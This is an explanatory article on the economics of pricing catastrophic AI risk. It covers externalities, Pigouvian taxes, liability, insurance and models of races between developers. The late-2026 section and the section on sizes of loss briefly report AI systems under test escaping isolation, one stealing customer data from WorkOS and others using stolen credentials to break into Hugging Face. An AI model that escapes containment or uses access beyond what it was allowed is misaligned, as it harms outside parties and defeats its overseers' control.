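# Pricing Catastrophic AI Risk: Market Failure, Discount Rates, Liability, Insurance and Taxes

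## Externalities, catastrophic loss and the idea of pricing risk

Pricing catastrophic AI risk means making the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system pay for the chance that the system causes very large harm to other people. The payment can be a tax before release, an insurance premium, or damages that a court awards afterwards. At present the developer collects the revenue from a more capable system, while most of the loss from a disaster would fall on people who own no part of the company and had no say in the release. Economists developed the method for smaller harms, especially pollution. The English economist Arthur Pigou (1877–1959) proposed what is now called the Pigouvian tax, and since the 1960s governments have used it widely against environmental damage. The method is harder to apply to AI because the worst losses could exceed what any company owns, and the most extreme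 disasters would leave nobody alive to collect payment.

### What a price does to a decision

A firm keeps producing until one more unit would cost more to make than it sells for. CORE Econ's *Solving the problem*, part of an online economics textbook, has an exercise about a factory that builds robots next to a dormitory for night-shift nurses. Each robot sells for $340. The first costs about $100 to build and each further one about $2 more than the last, so the factory stops at the 120th, which costs $340.

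The factory is also noisy, and the nurses sleep during the day. The noise from building the 120th robot does them another $120 of harm. That robot therefore costs $460 in all and sells for $340, but the factory builds it anyway because it doesn't pay the $120.

Economists call such a cost an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who had no part in the decision and that is not included in the price. CORE Econ's *The external effects of pollution* gives the example of a plantation that pollutes a fishery downstream. If one company owned both, it would weigh the dead fish against the extra crop even if no law required it to. The externality exists because the two have different owners. Internalizing the cost means making the decision-maker bear it, whether through a merger, a tax, liability or a contract.

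A Pigouvian tax equals the external harm from one more unit of an activity. In the robot example, the harm grows with output, and the 80th robot costs the nurses $80. If the government taxes each robot $80, the factory keeps $260 of the $340 that buyers pay. The 80th robot costs the factory $260 to make, so it stops there. At that output, the full cost of the last robot ($260 plus $80) equals its price. The right tax is $80 rather than $120 because it has to match the harm at the output where the factory ought to stop. The government has to estimate that harm before it has seen the factory run at that level.

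The government could limit output to 80 robots with a tax, a cap, or a requirement that the factory compensate the nurses for the noise of every robot. The $6,400 in the table below comes from CORE Econ, and the other sums are calculated from its cost lines.

| Policy | Robots a day | Factory's surplus | Nurses' loss after any payment | Tax revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | $14,400 | $7,200 | $0 | $7,200 |
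| Cap of 80 | 80 | $12,800 | $3,200 | $0 | $9,600 |
| Tax of $80 a robot | 80 | $6,400 | $3,200 | $6,400 | $9,600 |
| Full compensation | 80 | $9,600 | $0 | $0 | $9,600 |

All three policies raise the total by $2,400 a day and differ only in who gets the money. They are the simplest forms of the instruments available for AI: an outright limit, a tax, and liability for damage. The result depends on the government knowing both cost lines, and CORE Econ warns that the cost to outsiders is usually the hard one to measure. The last column also adds the nurses' dollars to the factory's, which assumes that the money value of a night's sleep doesn't depend on how rich the sleeper is. CORE Econ calls that assumption questionable.

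What the government taxes also matters. Banana growers in Guadeloupe and Martinique used chlordecone, a pesticide first listed as a carcinogen in 1979 but not banned until 1993. It may stay in the soil for 700 years. A tax on chlordecone would have given growers a reason to change pesticide, whereas a tax on bananas would only have shrunk the crop. CORE Econ adds that bananas grown with chlordecone cost society more than they sold for, so a tax covering the full harm would have ended its use. A tax on an AI developer's revenue has the same weakness as the banana tax, since it takes as much from a careful developer as from a reckless one with the same sales.

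### When a market needs no correction

The argument for intervening starts from a theorem about markets that need no help. Economists describe an outcome as Pareto efficient when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The first welfare theorem holds that a competitive market, once it has settled, reaches such an outcome, provided certain conditions hold. Autor (2025), in *General equilibrium in a pure exchange economy*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists four: no externalities, perfect competition, no transaction costs and full information. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, states the theorem for markets that are complete as well as competitive. CORE Econ's *External effects* adds the legal footing, since few people would pay for something that others could simply take. In plain words, a market is efficient when:

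- Property rights are secure: people can keep what they own, shut others out of it and sell it, and a court will back them.
- Information is full: buyers and sellers know what a product does, and what it might do to them.
- There are no externalities: whoever decides bears all the costs and gets all the benefits.
- There is competition: no buyer or seller is big enough to move the price alone.
- Markets are complete: people can trade everything they care about, at a negligible cost of striking the deal.

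Completeness is the least familiar of these and matters a lot for rare disasters. Hammond's account allows for uncertainty by treating the same thing delivered in two different events as two different goods. For example, a promise of $1,000 if a cyberattack closes the local hospital next year is one good, and a promise of $1,000 if the hospital stays open is another. In a complete market, both would have a price. Anyone could buy cover against any loss an AI system might cause, and the price of that cover would be public evidence of how dangerous traders thought the system was.

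Efficiency is a modest standard. Autor points out that giving everything to one person can be Pareto efficient. A price can also restore efficiency without compensating the victims. In the tax row of the table, the nurses still lose $3,200 a day and the government keeps the revenue.

Sometimes the parties can fix an externality themselves. The nurses would gain $120 if the factory skipped the 120th robot, and the factory would lose almost nothing, so they could make a deal. The economist Ronald Coase made this argument in 1960. *Externalities* (Helbling 2017), an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, says such deals require clear property rights, low transaction costs, and no uncertainty or hidden information. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a free-market economist, describes how they get harder as the harm spreads. A bakery can settle with its neighbours over noise, perhaps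 by giving them free bread. It can't negotiate with a whole city over smoke, so the city government has to act, and pollution that crosses every border requires governments to agree with one another. The risk of extinction from AI is harder still to address, because people also disagree about whether the harm is real and when it would come.

When bargaining is hopeless, according to Hammond's analysis, the price of creating one unit of an externality should equal the sum of the marginal damages to everyone it affects, and every firm that creates it should face the same price. That sum covers one dormitory in the robot factory example, but for a risk to all of humanity it covers some eight billion people, not counting those not yet born.

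### Three sizes of loss

AI systems can do harm on very different scales, and the instruments that suit one scale can be useless on another.

Ordinary harm is the kind that courts and insurers deal with every week. An AI security tool under test broke into the American software company WorkOS in October 2026 and took customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026). Losses of this size can recur often enough to leave a record that insurers can use to set prices. The yearly chance of a house fire, for instance, is about 1 in 300.

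A compensable catastrophe is a very large loss after which courts, insurers and claimants still exist. The COVID pandemic was a loss on this scale. It killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and governments, banks and courts were still working afterwards. An AI system that crippled power grids or payment networks across several countries would cause a compensable catastrophe, so long as those countries recovered.

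An extinction loss leaves nobody to sue, to pay or to receive payment. Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture from May 2026, shows with a standard formula for social welfare why this is more than a bigger version of the catastrophe above:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt, summed from today onward without end

Here c_t is consumption at time t and u is the wellbeing people get from it. The term with ρ, the discount rate, reduces the weight of later years, and E averages over all possible outcomes. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A pandemic or war lowers c_t until consumption recovers, but extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, which removes every later year from the sum.

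The lecture puts a disaster in the same class if it permanently rules out recovery, even when some people survive. This test is also useful for anyone designing a price, because a pricing instrument depends on the institutions behind it surviving the disaster. If an AI system seized control and destroyed governments, there might be survivors, but no court would hear their claims and no insurer would pay them.

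The distinction between a compensable catastrophe and an extinction loss matters because most ways of pricing risk rely on a payment after the event. Liability makes a developer careful because a court could later order it to pay damages, but that threat has no force if the same event destroys the court, the victims and the developer. Insurance also fails, because an insurer that covered extinction would never pay a claim. It could sell the policy at any premium and would have no reason to check whether the developer was careful. Financial markets have a similar gap, since nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will end.

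A tax or a deposit avoids this difficulty because the government collects the money in advance. But the government must then estimate the size of a loss that has never happened, and it will have no later claims to correct the estimate against. A limit on what developers may release does not require putting a money value on the loss, but somebody still has to judge how likely the loss is and how much benefit would be lost under the limit.

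A catastrophe could also harm future people, whom no instrument can reach directly. According to the lecture, they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue, or compensate the living for protecting them. How much the price of risk should rise to account for them depends on ethics as well as economics, because on some views extinction wrongs only the people alive when it happens.

### A deployment decision to carry through

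A single fictional example makes it possible to compare the instruments in monetary terms. Its figures are invented for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for any real company or system.

- A developer is worth $1 trillion.
- It expects $10 billion in profit from one deployment, meaning the release of one new AI system.
- The deployment carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a compensable catastrophe that costs other people $5 trillion.
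- It also carries a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction.

The expected loss from the catastrophe is its size multiplied by its probability, or $5 trillion × 1/10,000 = $500 million. Leaving extinction aside, that is the external cost of the deployment, or one-twentieth of the profit. A developer that had to pay it would still deploy and expect to keep $9.5 billion.

In this case the charge doesn't stop the deployment, but it can still change how the developer goes about it. Suppose an extra round of testing would cost $200 million and halve the chance of the catastrophe. Society gains $250 million from the testing, which is more than the testing costs. A developer that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to pay for the testing. If the charge tracks the risk, however, testing cuts the developer's bill from $500 million to $250 million, leaving it $50 million better off after paying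 for the tests. The Treasury lecture expresses the general problem as MSB(M) > MPB(M), meaning that one more unit of mitigation M benefits society more than it benefits the party that would pay for it, and a good price closes that gap. A flat fee of $500 million, owed whether or not the developer tests, would collect twice the $250 million owed on a tested system but give the developer no financial reason to test.

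The $5 trillion loss in the example is five times what the developer is worth, so a court could not recover the full sum even if it ruled against the developer on every point. Real cases may have the same problem.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a hub where developers share AI models. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) report in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* that OpenAI had set the models to attempt "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" in what should have been a highly isolated environment. An AI agent got onto the internet, and the models used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would help with the task.

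Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run that test, so its loss is a textbook externality. The harm was ordinary in size, and the incident gives no basis for putting the odds of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 or any other number. But it does show that systems developers already have can attack an outside company without anyone ordering them to, and that the harm can begin during testing, before there is a product to tax or a customer to sign a contract.

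Anyone who wants to put a price on a deployment like the one in the example has a series of jobs to do, roughly in this order:

1. Find which of the five market conditions fail for AI.
2. Work out how competition between developers changes what each of them spends on safety.
3. Estimate the expected harm in money, including a value for extinction.
4. Choose a discount rate for harm that falls in later years.
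5. Check how much of the risk financial markets already price.
6. Set liability rules, and see what they can recover from a developer that cannot pay in full.
7. Test whether developers can buy insurance for the loss, or whether governments should require it.
8. Design taxes, permits and deposits that take the money before deployment.
9. Decide where a limit should replace a price.
10. Add up how much of the risk all these prices capture together.

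## Finding which market conditions fail

All five conditions for an efficient market fail to some degree for advanced AI, but for different reasons, so they need different remedies. A tax can correct an externality if the government can roughly estimate the harm. If nobody knows the odds of harm, the tax is a guess, and spending money on estimating those odds may do more good. It therefore helps to examine each condition separately before setting a price.

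### Property rights

Galiani's *AI at Your Side* illustrates Coase's argument with a rancher whose cattle damage a neighbouring farmer's land. Each steer sells for $300 and does $100 of damage. The fourth steer costs $250 to raise and the fifth costs $300. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he stops at three steers, because a fourth would earn him $50 and cost him $100 in damages. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer pays him to keep fewer. Any payment between $50 and $100 for giving up the fourth steer leaves both men better off. The rancher keeps three steers in either case, and the legal rule affects only who pays whom.

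Coase thought any such deal had to start from clear rights, since without an "initial delimitation of rights there can be no market transactions". *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards* (2026), a ScheerPost opinion piece, applies this to AI. It argues that AI's harms have no price because nobody has defined the rights, and that legislators could fix that. The argument is reasonable for data, where a developer can at least find the people whose work it wants and pay them.

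For a catastrophe, bargaining over the right is harder than defining it. Suppose a law gave every person a right not to face the 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion loss in the running example. The developer would then need the consent of some eight billion people. The expected loss of $500 million comes to about six cents each, too little to be worth negotiating over. But a single refusal could block the deployment, so each person also has a reason to hold out for much more than six cents. If the law gave the right to the developer instead, the eight billion would have to raise money to pay the developer not to deploy, and each could leave the others to pay.

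AI itself might make such bargains easier. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. A delivery truck's agent would face a higher price for emitting diesel fumes near a house where a child has asthma, and would either pay it or take another street. Ten thousand residents could agree on a joint price for a factory's emissions almost instantly. Krier suggests taxing people on whatever price they name, to discourage them from naming absurd ones.

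Krier concedes that the scheme doesn't cover catastrophic risk. Someone who intends to release a pathogen doesn't want to bargain, and Krier leaves that threat to the state, which should forbid the act instead of pricing it. A developer that takes a small risk for profit would probably be willing to bargain, but a promise to pay after an extinction is worthless, and a payment beforehand requires both sides to agree on odds that nobody knows. Krier also points out that who holds the rights at the start affects the result even when bargaining is easy. A poor farmer may sell a right for very little because he needs the cash, and people tend to demand far more to give up a right than they would have paid to get it.

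People who don't exist yet can't bargain over the risk, however easy bargaining becomes. Andrew Leigh, an economist and politician, notes in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury that their interests count today only as far as living people choose to care. About 100 billion humans have lived so far, and trillions more might. On what philosophers call the total view, a happy life that never happens is a loss, so most of the people who would bid for humanity's survival can't. On a person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing, but even on that view, children born into a world impoverished by a recoverable catastrophe would have had no say in the risk. The only remedy is for someone alive to bid for them. For example, a government could add an amount on their behalf to whatever it charges.

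Coase's bargain also requires a court that will still exist afterwards to enforce it. A reader commenting on *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* treats this as the central problem and would first strengthen property rights, through legal limits on AI and governments that are harder to overthrow.

Some writers would instead give AI systems a stake in the legal order. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, uses game theory to argue that under today's law humans and AIs would each do best by disabling the other side, even though the conflict would badly harm both. Giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue would let the two sides trade in small, repeated steps. Guive adds in *The case for AI property rights* that once seizing property becomes normal, every owner fears being the next victim. Both proposals assume that AI systems want things property can buy and need the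 cooperation of other owners, because a system that could take everything by itself would have much less to fear from losing the protection of the courts.

### Information

Buyers often can't tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one. In a 2024 law review article, the legal scholar Noam Kolt gives the example of AI tools that write code. Engineers who buy them may not be able to judge how secure the code is, so they don't pay more for a tool that writes safer code. They may also doubt that any developer could deliver one, and so never ask for it. Askell's *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem* lists the usual reasons firms make safe products: customers, liability law and regulation. All three can become too weak when the firm knows much more than everyone else.

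Developers know more than their customers, but even they don't know the odds of a disaster. According to the Australian Treasury's lecture, a survey asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, using three different wordings. The median answer was 5 percent or 10 percent, depending on the wording. An estimate that can double when the question is reworded is a weak basis for a price. The lecture also warns of dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which are missing from any estimate.

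Another information problem, the difficulty of checking AI's work, gets worse as AI improves. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of having an AI system do a task with the cost of having a person check the result. More computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of doing the task, but human time and experience limit how far the cost of checking can fall. The first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Long tasks done by autonomous agents are much harder to check, and the economists expect a growing range of work to be cheap to produce but too expensive to check.

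A hypothetical example shows why a firm might release an AI-written program without checking it thoroughly. Suppose an AI agent writes the program for $20, and a thorough check takes $1,000 of an engineer's time. One program in a hundred has a serious flaw, which costs the firm $20,000 in lost business and costs outsiders $200,000. The check is worth doing because it prevents an expected loss of $2,200. But the firm bears only $200 of that loss, so it saves money by skipping the check. When a human programmer charged $3,000 for the same job, the check added a third to the cost. With the AI agent, the check makes the program about fifty times as expensive, so a rival that skips it can charge far less.

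Catalini and his co-authors describe the same combination of private gain and shared risk, calling the harm to everyone else a "Trojan Horse" externality. Using a second AI system to check the work may not help much, because systems with similar training can miss the same errors. The supply of human checkers could also shrink, because people learn to judge expert work by first doing routine work, which firms are automating. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats a population's ability to scrutinize AI output as a shared resource. A person who lets an AI do the thinking accounts for the loss of their own skill but ignores the small loss to everyone else.

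These models are theoretical, and their pessimistic conclusions depend on checking remaining expensive. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in tools that turn an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly, which would narrow the gap. They also want governments to require standard incident reports and records of what agents did. Without such records, a regulator couldn't tell whether a developer had qualified for a lower charge.

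### Externalities and public goods

Even with perfect information, the developer would have little reason to pay for other people's safety. Kolt gives the example of a faulty code-writing tool. The engineers who use it bear a little of the loss, but most of it falls on people who run the finished software and may never have heard of the tool. They will have trouble proving where the fault came from, and each of them may lose too little to justify a lawsuit. If the flaw is in very widely used software, the damage may be more than any single company or insurer can cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that firms have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

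Kolt concludes that developers underinvest in safety, and notes that only about two percent of papers at the leading AI conference dealt with it. That figure is weak evidence, because nobody knows what share would be right and firms don't publish all their safety work. The argument that developers wouldn't bear the full loss from a catastrophe is stronger, and it would hold even if the share of safety papers were much higher.

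Safety knowledge has a second problem that a charge for harm doesn't solve, which is that it's a public good. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and nobody can exclude people who don't pay. The Australian Treasury's lecture describes human survival as a public good for the whole world. If one country pays for better safeguards, the risk drops everywhere, so each government can hope that another will pay.

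The same thing happens among companies. Suppose ten developers are each about to make the deployment in the running example, and each is paying a $500 million charge that tracks its risk. A new testing method would cost $600 million to invent and would halve the chance of catastrophe for all ten. That would cut each developer's charge by $250 million, saving $2.5 billion in all. Even though the charge is set exactly right, no single developer would spend $600 million to save $250 million unless it could sell the method to the other nine.

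The usual remedy is public funding. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends grants for exploratory safety research because the costs come first and much of the benefit goes to others. Mandatory insurance might also work if all developers had to join the same insurer, because they would then fund the research together.

The lecture also uses a simple model to examine the direction of research. Extinction risk in the model rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defences, such as alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring. Companies can sell capability, while much of the value of defence goes to rivals and future generations, so markets will produce too much capability relative to defence. A government could tax capability and subsidize defence, but it would have to tell them apart. That can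 be hard because, as the lecture's examples from biology show, better modelling helps to design both vaccines and pathogens.

### Competition and complete markets

The market also falls short on competition, because only a few companies build the most capable AI systems. Letting in more rivals, the standard remedy, is doubtful here because a firm with market power sells less than competitive firms would, and selling less of a harmful product does less harm. More rivals could also increase the pressure to cut corners.

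Markets for AI risk are also incomplete. Insurers may one day insure against catastrophes whose victims can be compensated, but a policy against extinction would never pay a claim, so a government that wants a price for that risk has to set one itself.

### Several weaknesses at once

In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, the free-market economist James Miller argues that AI risk combines almost every known weakness of markets. He cites the worldwide scale of the harm, the disagreement about whether it is real, and its timing. The benefits come now and the harm later, and politicians have little reason to act on harm that will come after they leave office.

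Miller compares this with a house whose roof will fail in ten years. An owner who plans to sell this year still has a reason to fix it, because buyers will pay less for a house with a bad roof. Nobody owns a title to humanity's future that they could sell, so the politician and the developer have no resale price to protect.

He also considers the companies' employees. An engineer who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may still see little point in quitting, because the company would hire somebody almost as good. The work could therefore continue even if everyone involved believed it was dangerous and was willing to give up wealth for more safety.

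Miller addresses readers who already think that AI smarter than humans would be very dangerous, and he offers no evidence that they are right. Climate change shares several of the features he lists, but one difference is that AI risk is harder to measure. He notes that concrete air-quality readings helped governments clean up city air, and no instrument gives a comparable reading for the chance that an AI system escapes control.

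### Whether developers already bear the risk

One objection is that an AI system that killed everyone would also kill its developers, so they would seem to have every reason to be careful already. If so, much of this would be unnecessary for the worst outcome.

In the running example, the deployment carries a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction. Suppose the developer has 5,000 staff and owners, and each would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, which values a life at $10 million. Their combined expected loss from extinction is $50,000, against an expected profit of $10 billion. If each cared about ten relatives and friends as much as about themselves, the expected loss would rise to $550,000, and the profit would still be about 18,000 times larger.

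If they counted only their own lives, the same people would also pay at most $25,000 for a test that halved the chance of extinction. They are 5,000 of eight billion people, so more than 99.9999 percent of the lives at risk are other people's. At these odds, the owners' fear of death would match the profit only if the company had a billion owners.

Self-interest does restrain the insiders when the risk is high enough. If each life is valued at $10 million, their expected loss equals their profit when the chance of extinction reaches 1 in 5. The true threshold is surely lower, because few people would accept a 1 in 5 chance of death for their $2 million share. But even if the insiders refused any risk above 1 in 1,000, they would still accept one a thousand times larger than the risk in the example.

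AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) makes the same argument without involving money. Someone deciding whether to release the largest AI model so far thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is the dangerous one. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as they care about their own career. Cancelling the project would remove the 1 percent risk but badly damage their career, so they go ahead. If they also believe that a competitor would release a similar model anyway, they have even less reason to hold back.

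The objection is more convincing for smaller harms, because a company that causes accidents loses customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that rents a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking hurts the agency's reputation. Each agency therefore buys safety training data until the next piece costs as much as it saves. If the provider adds little safety training of its own, the amount is:

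k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the part of the agency's own accident costs that more data could reduce, A is how strongly its profit responds to its costs, λ is the price of data, and β is how quickly accidents fall as data grows. With β = 1, quadrupling b doubles the amount of data the agency buys. The formula leaves out harm to people outside the deal unless a fine or a lawsuit adds it to b.

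In this model, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates don't capture all the value of a safer AI model. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, so the result supports relying on reputation for everyday errors but doesn't apply to rare disasters.

Leaders may also be a partial exception to the arithmetic. A comment under Miller's essay points out that a chief executive has much more control than a replaceable engineer. A chief executive who valued survival and thought the danger was close could move the company's money from capability to safety. How much this helps depends on what the executive believes. One who put the odds of catastrophe at one in a billion would be unafraid and could still be wrong. That would be an information failure, which better evidence would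 do more to fix than an appeal to self-interest.

AI also has external benefits, and critics of a charge are right to count them. Suppose the deployment in the example gave outsiders $2 billion of benefits that the developer couldn't charge for, such as faster medical research. The deployment would then be worth even more to society than to the developer. Subsidizing the benefit would be a better response than waiving the $500 million charge for risk, because without the charge the developer would again have no financial reason to buy the $200 million test, which would still be worthwhile for society.

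### Where governments could do worse

Market failure doesn't prove that a government would do better. The Australian Treasury's lecture explains why governments neglect prevention too. Voters can see a minister respond to a crisis, but they can't see a disaster that the minister prevented. Each voter also has so little influence over a global risk that studying it hardly seems worthwhile. A government could also set the charge too high or too low. In the running example, a charge more than twenty times too high would exceed the profit and stop a deployment that was worth making, at least if we ignore extinction. A charge that the industry had lobbied down to almost nothing would change no decisions, but it could make the public think the problem had been dealt with.

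The danger is largest when governments themselves want the technology. Another comment under *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* gives the example of nuclear weapons. Governments built enough of them to destroy most cities in the developed world, even though contamination, accidents and escalation threatened their own citizens. The commenter expects governments to treat AI the same way, restricting the most powerful hardware and doing the work in their own laboratories. That could keep dangerous systems off the open market but still speed up their development, because a state laboratory doesn't need to make a profit and may have almost unlimited funds.

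Krier raises a related problem, drawn from the economist Daron Acemoglu. No outside authority can enforce a contract against the state, so a government can promise restraint and later abandon it. A charge for risk works on a private developer because the money leaves the company. If a government charged its own laboratory, it would only be moving money from one public account to another.

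## How competition between developers affects spending on safety

Competition can lead developers to spend less on safety than they would if they decided together. Suppose two developers are each about to make the deployment in the running example, and each pays a $500 million charge based on its risk. Without a rival, a developer would spend the extra $200 million on testing, because it would halve the charge. But testing takes time, and if launching second moves $500 million of profit to the rival, a developer that tests when its rival doesn't ends up $450 million worse off than if it had skipped the testing too.

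If both test, they launch together, neither loses sales, and each gains $50 million. But either one could then gain $450 million by skipping the tests, so neither can count on the other. The $500 million is a cost to the company that waits but not to society, because it only moves from one company to another. A charge equal to the external harm therefore isn't enough to make developers test. The charge would have to reach $1.4 billion, nearly three times the harm, before a developer would test alone.

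### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

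A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is small, a team can overtake a more skilled rival by giving up a little safety.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01, and a win is worth 1, so it gains 0.01. The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team has a reason to make the cut, and so does its rival. Both stop cutting at s = 0.5, where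 a win is worth only 0.5 and the gain and the loss are both 0.005.

Each team still wins half the time, but the winner now causes a disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, even though both wanted to avoid a disaster and neither miscalculated.

When n teams are in the same position, each chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that number is above 1. The table shows the chance of disaster at µ = 1 for three levels of information, calculated from the paper's formulas.

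| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, the risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also rises when teams have more information, because they can tell when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to compensate. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (a level of 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

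More teams can also lower the risk. If skill matters a lot (µ = 5), enmity is 0.5, and each team knows only its own capability, increasing the number of teams from two to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with five teams the winner is rarely weak.

Later models give different results from Armstrong and colleagues' model on how information about rivals' capabilities affects risk. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing these capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, because states may learn either that they are close or that they are far apart. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before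 its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can respond to a rival that cheats.

### The number of developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. In the model, dividing the same total resources among more firms increases the share spent on speed and raises the risk of doom.

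When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris's account of the paper (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk on one side of the critical number of firms and lowers it on the other. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has enough to pursue both speed and safety. A tax on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few firms.

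*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable, during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

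In Gan's model, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. The chance is 53 percent with two racing labs and 81 percent with four or five. These figures aren't forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research.

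The model is more useful for separating the causes of the race. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)p

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early finish improves the odds of winning, and p is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. With three labs, this comes to about 8.3 percent a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, and another 0.5 comes from each lab counting only a third of the hazard it creates. The remaining 7.5 comes from competition for the prize. Under a common rule, only the 0.25 points from impatience remain.

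A charge for harm would make each lab count the whole hazard but leave the contest between labs in place. In this scenario, the charge cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest instead, while each lab still counts only a third of the hazard, cuts it to 12 percent. The relative size of these effects depends on how dangerous the race is to begin with. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the contest accounts for less than half of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the contest and the uncounted hazard can be removed.

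Requiring more safety spending also has a limited effect if labs can still race. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs also raise their share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same safety share under a common rule.

In this model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would end and all would slow to a common pace. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

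### When every developer shares the ruin

One might expect a big enough disaster to frighten everyone into waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if the disaster hits both players equally. The player that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. With probability 1 − π there is a disaster that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are:

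Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose a system costs $10 billion to deploy and is 90 percent likely to be safe. The leader earns V if it is safe, the follower earns nothing, and a disaster would cost each player D, or $500 billion. Each player wants to lead once V exceeds $11.1 billion, but the leader expects to gain overall only if V exceeds $66.7 billion, and the two together gain only above $122.2 billion. Between $11.1 billion and $66.7 billion, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each player rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose money. Doubling D raises the leader's break-even point from $66.7 billion to $122.2 billion but doesn't change the $11.1 billion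 threshold for wanting to lead.

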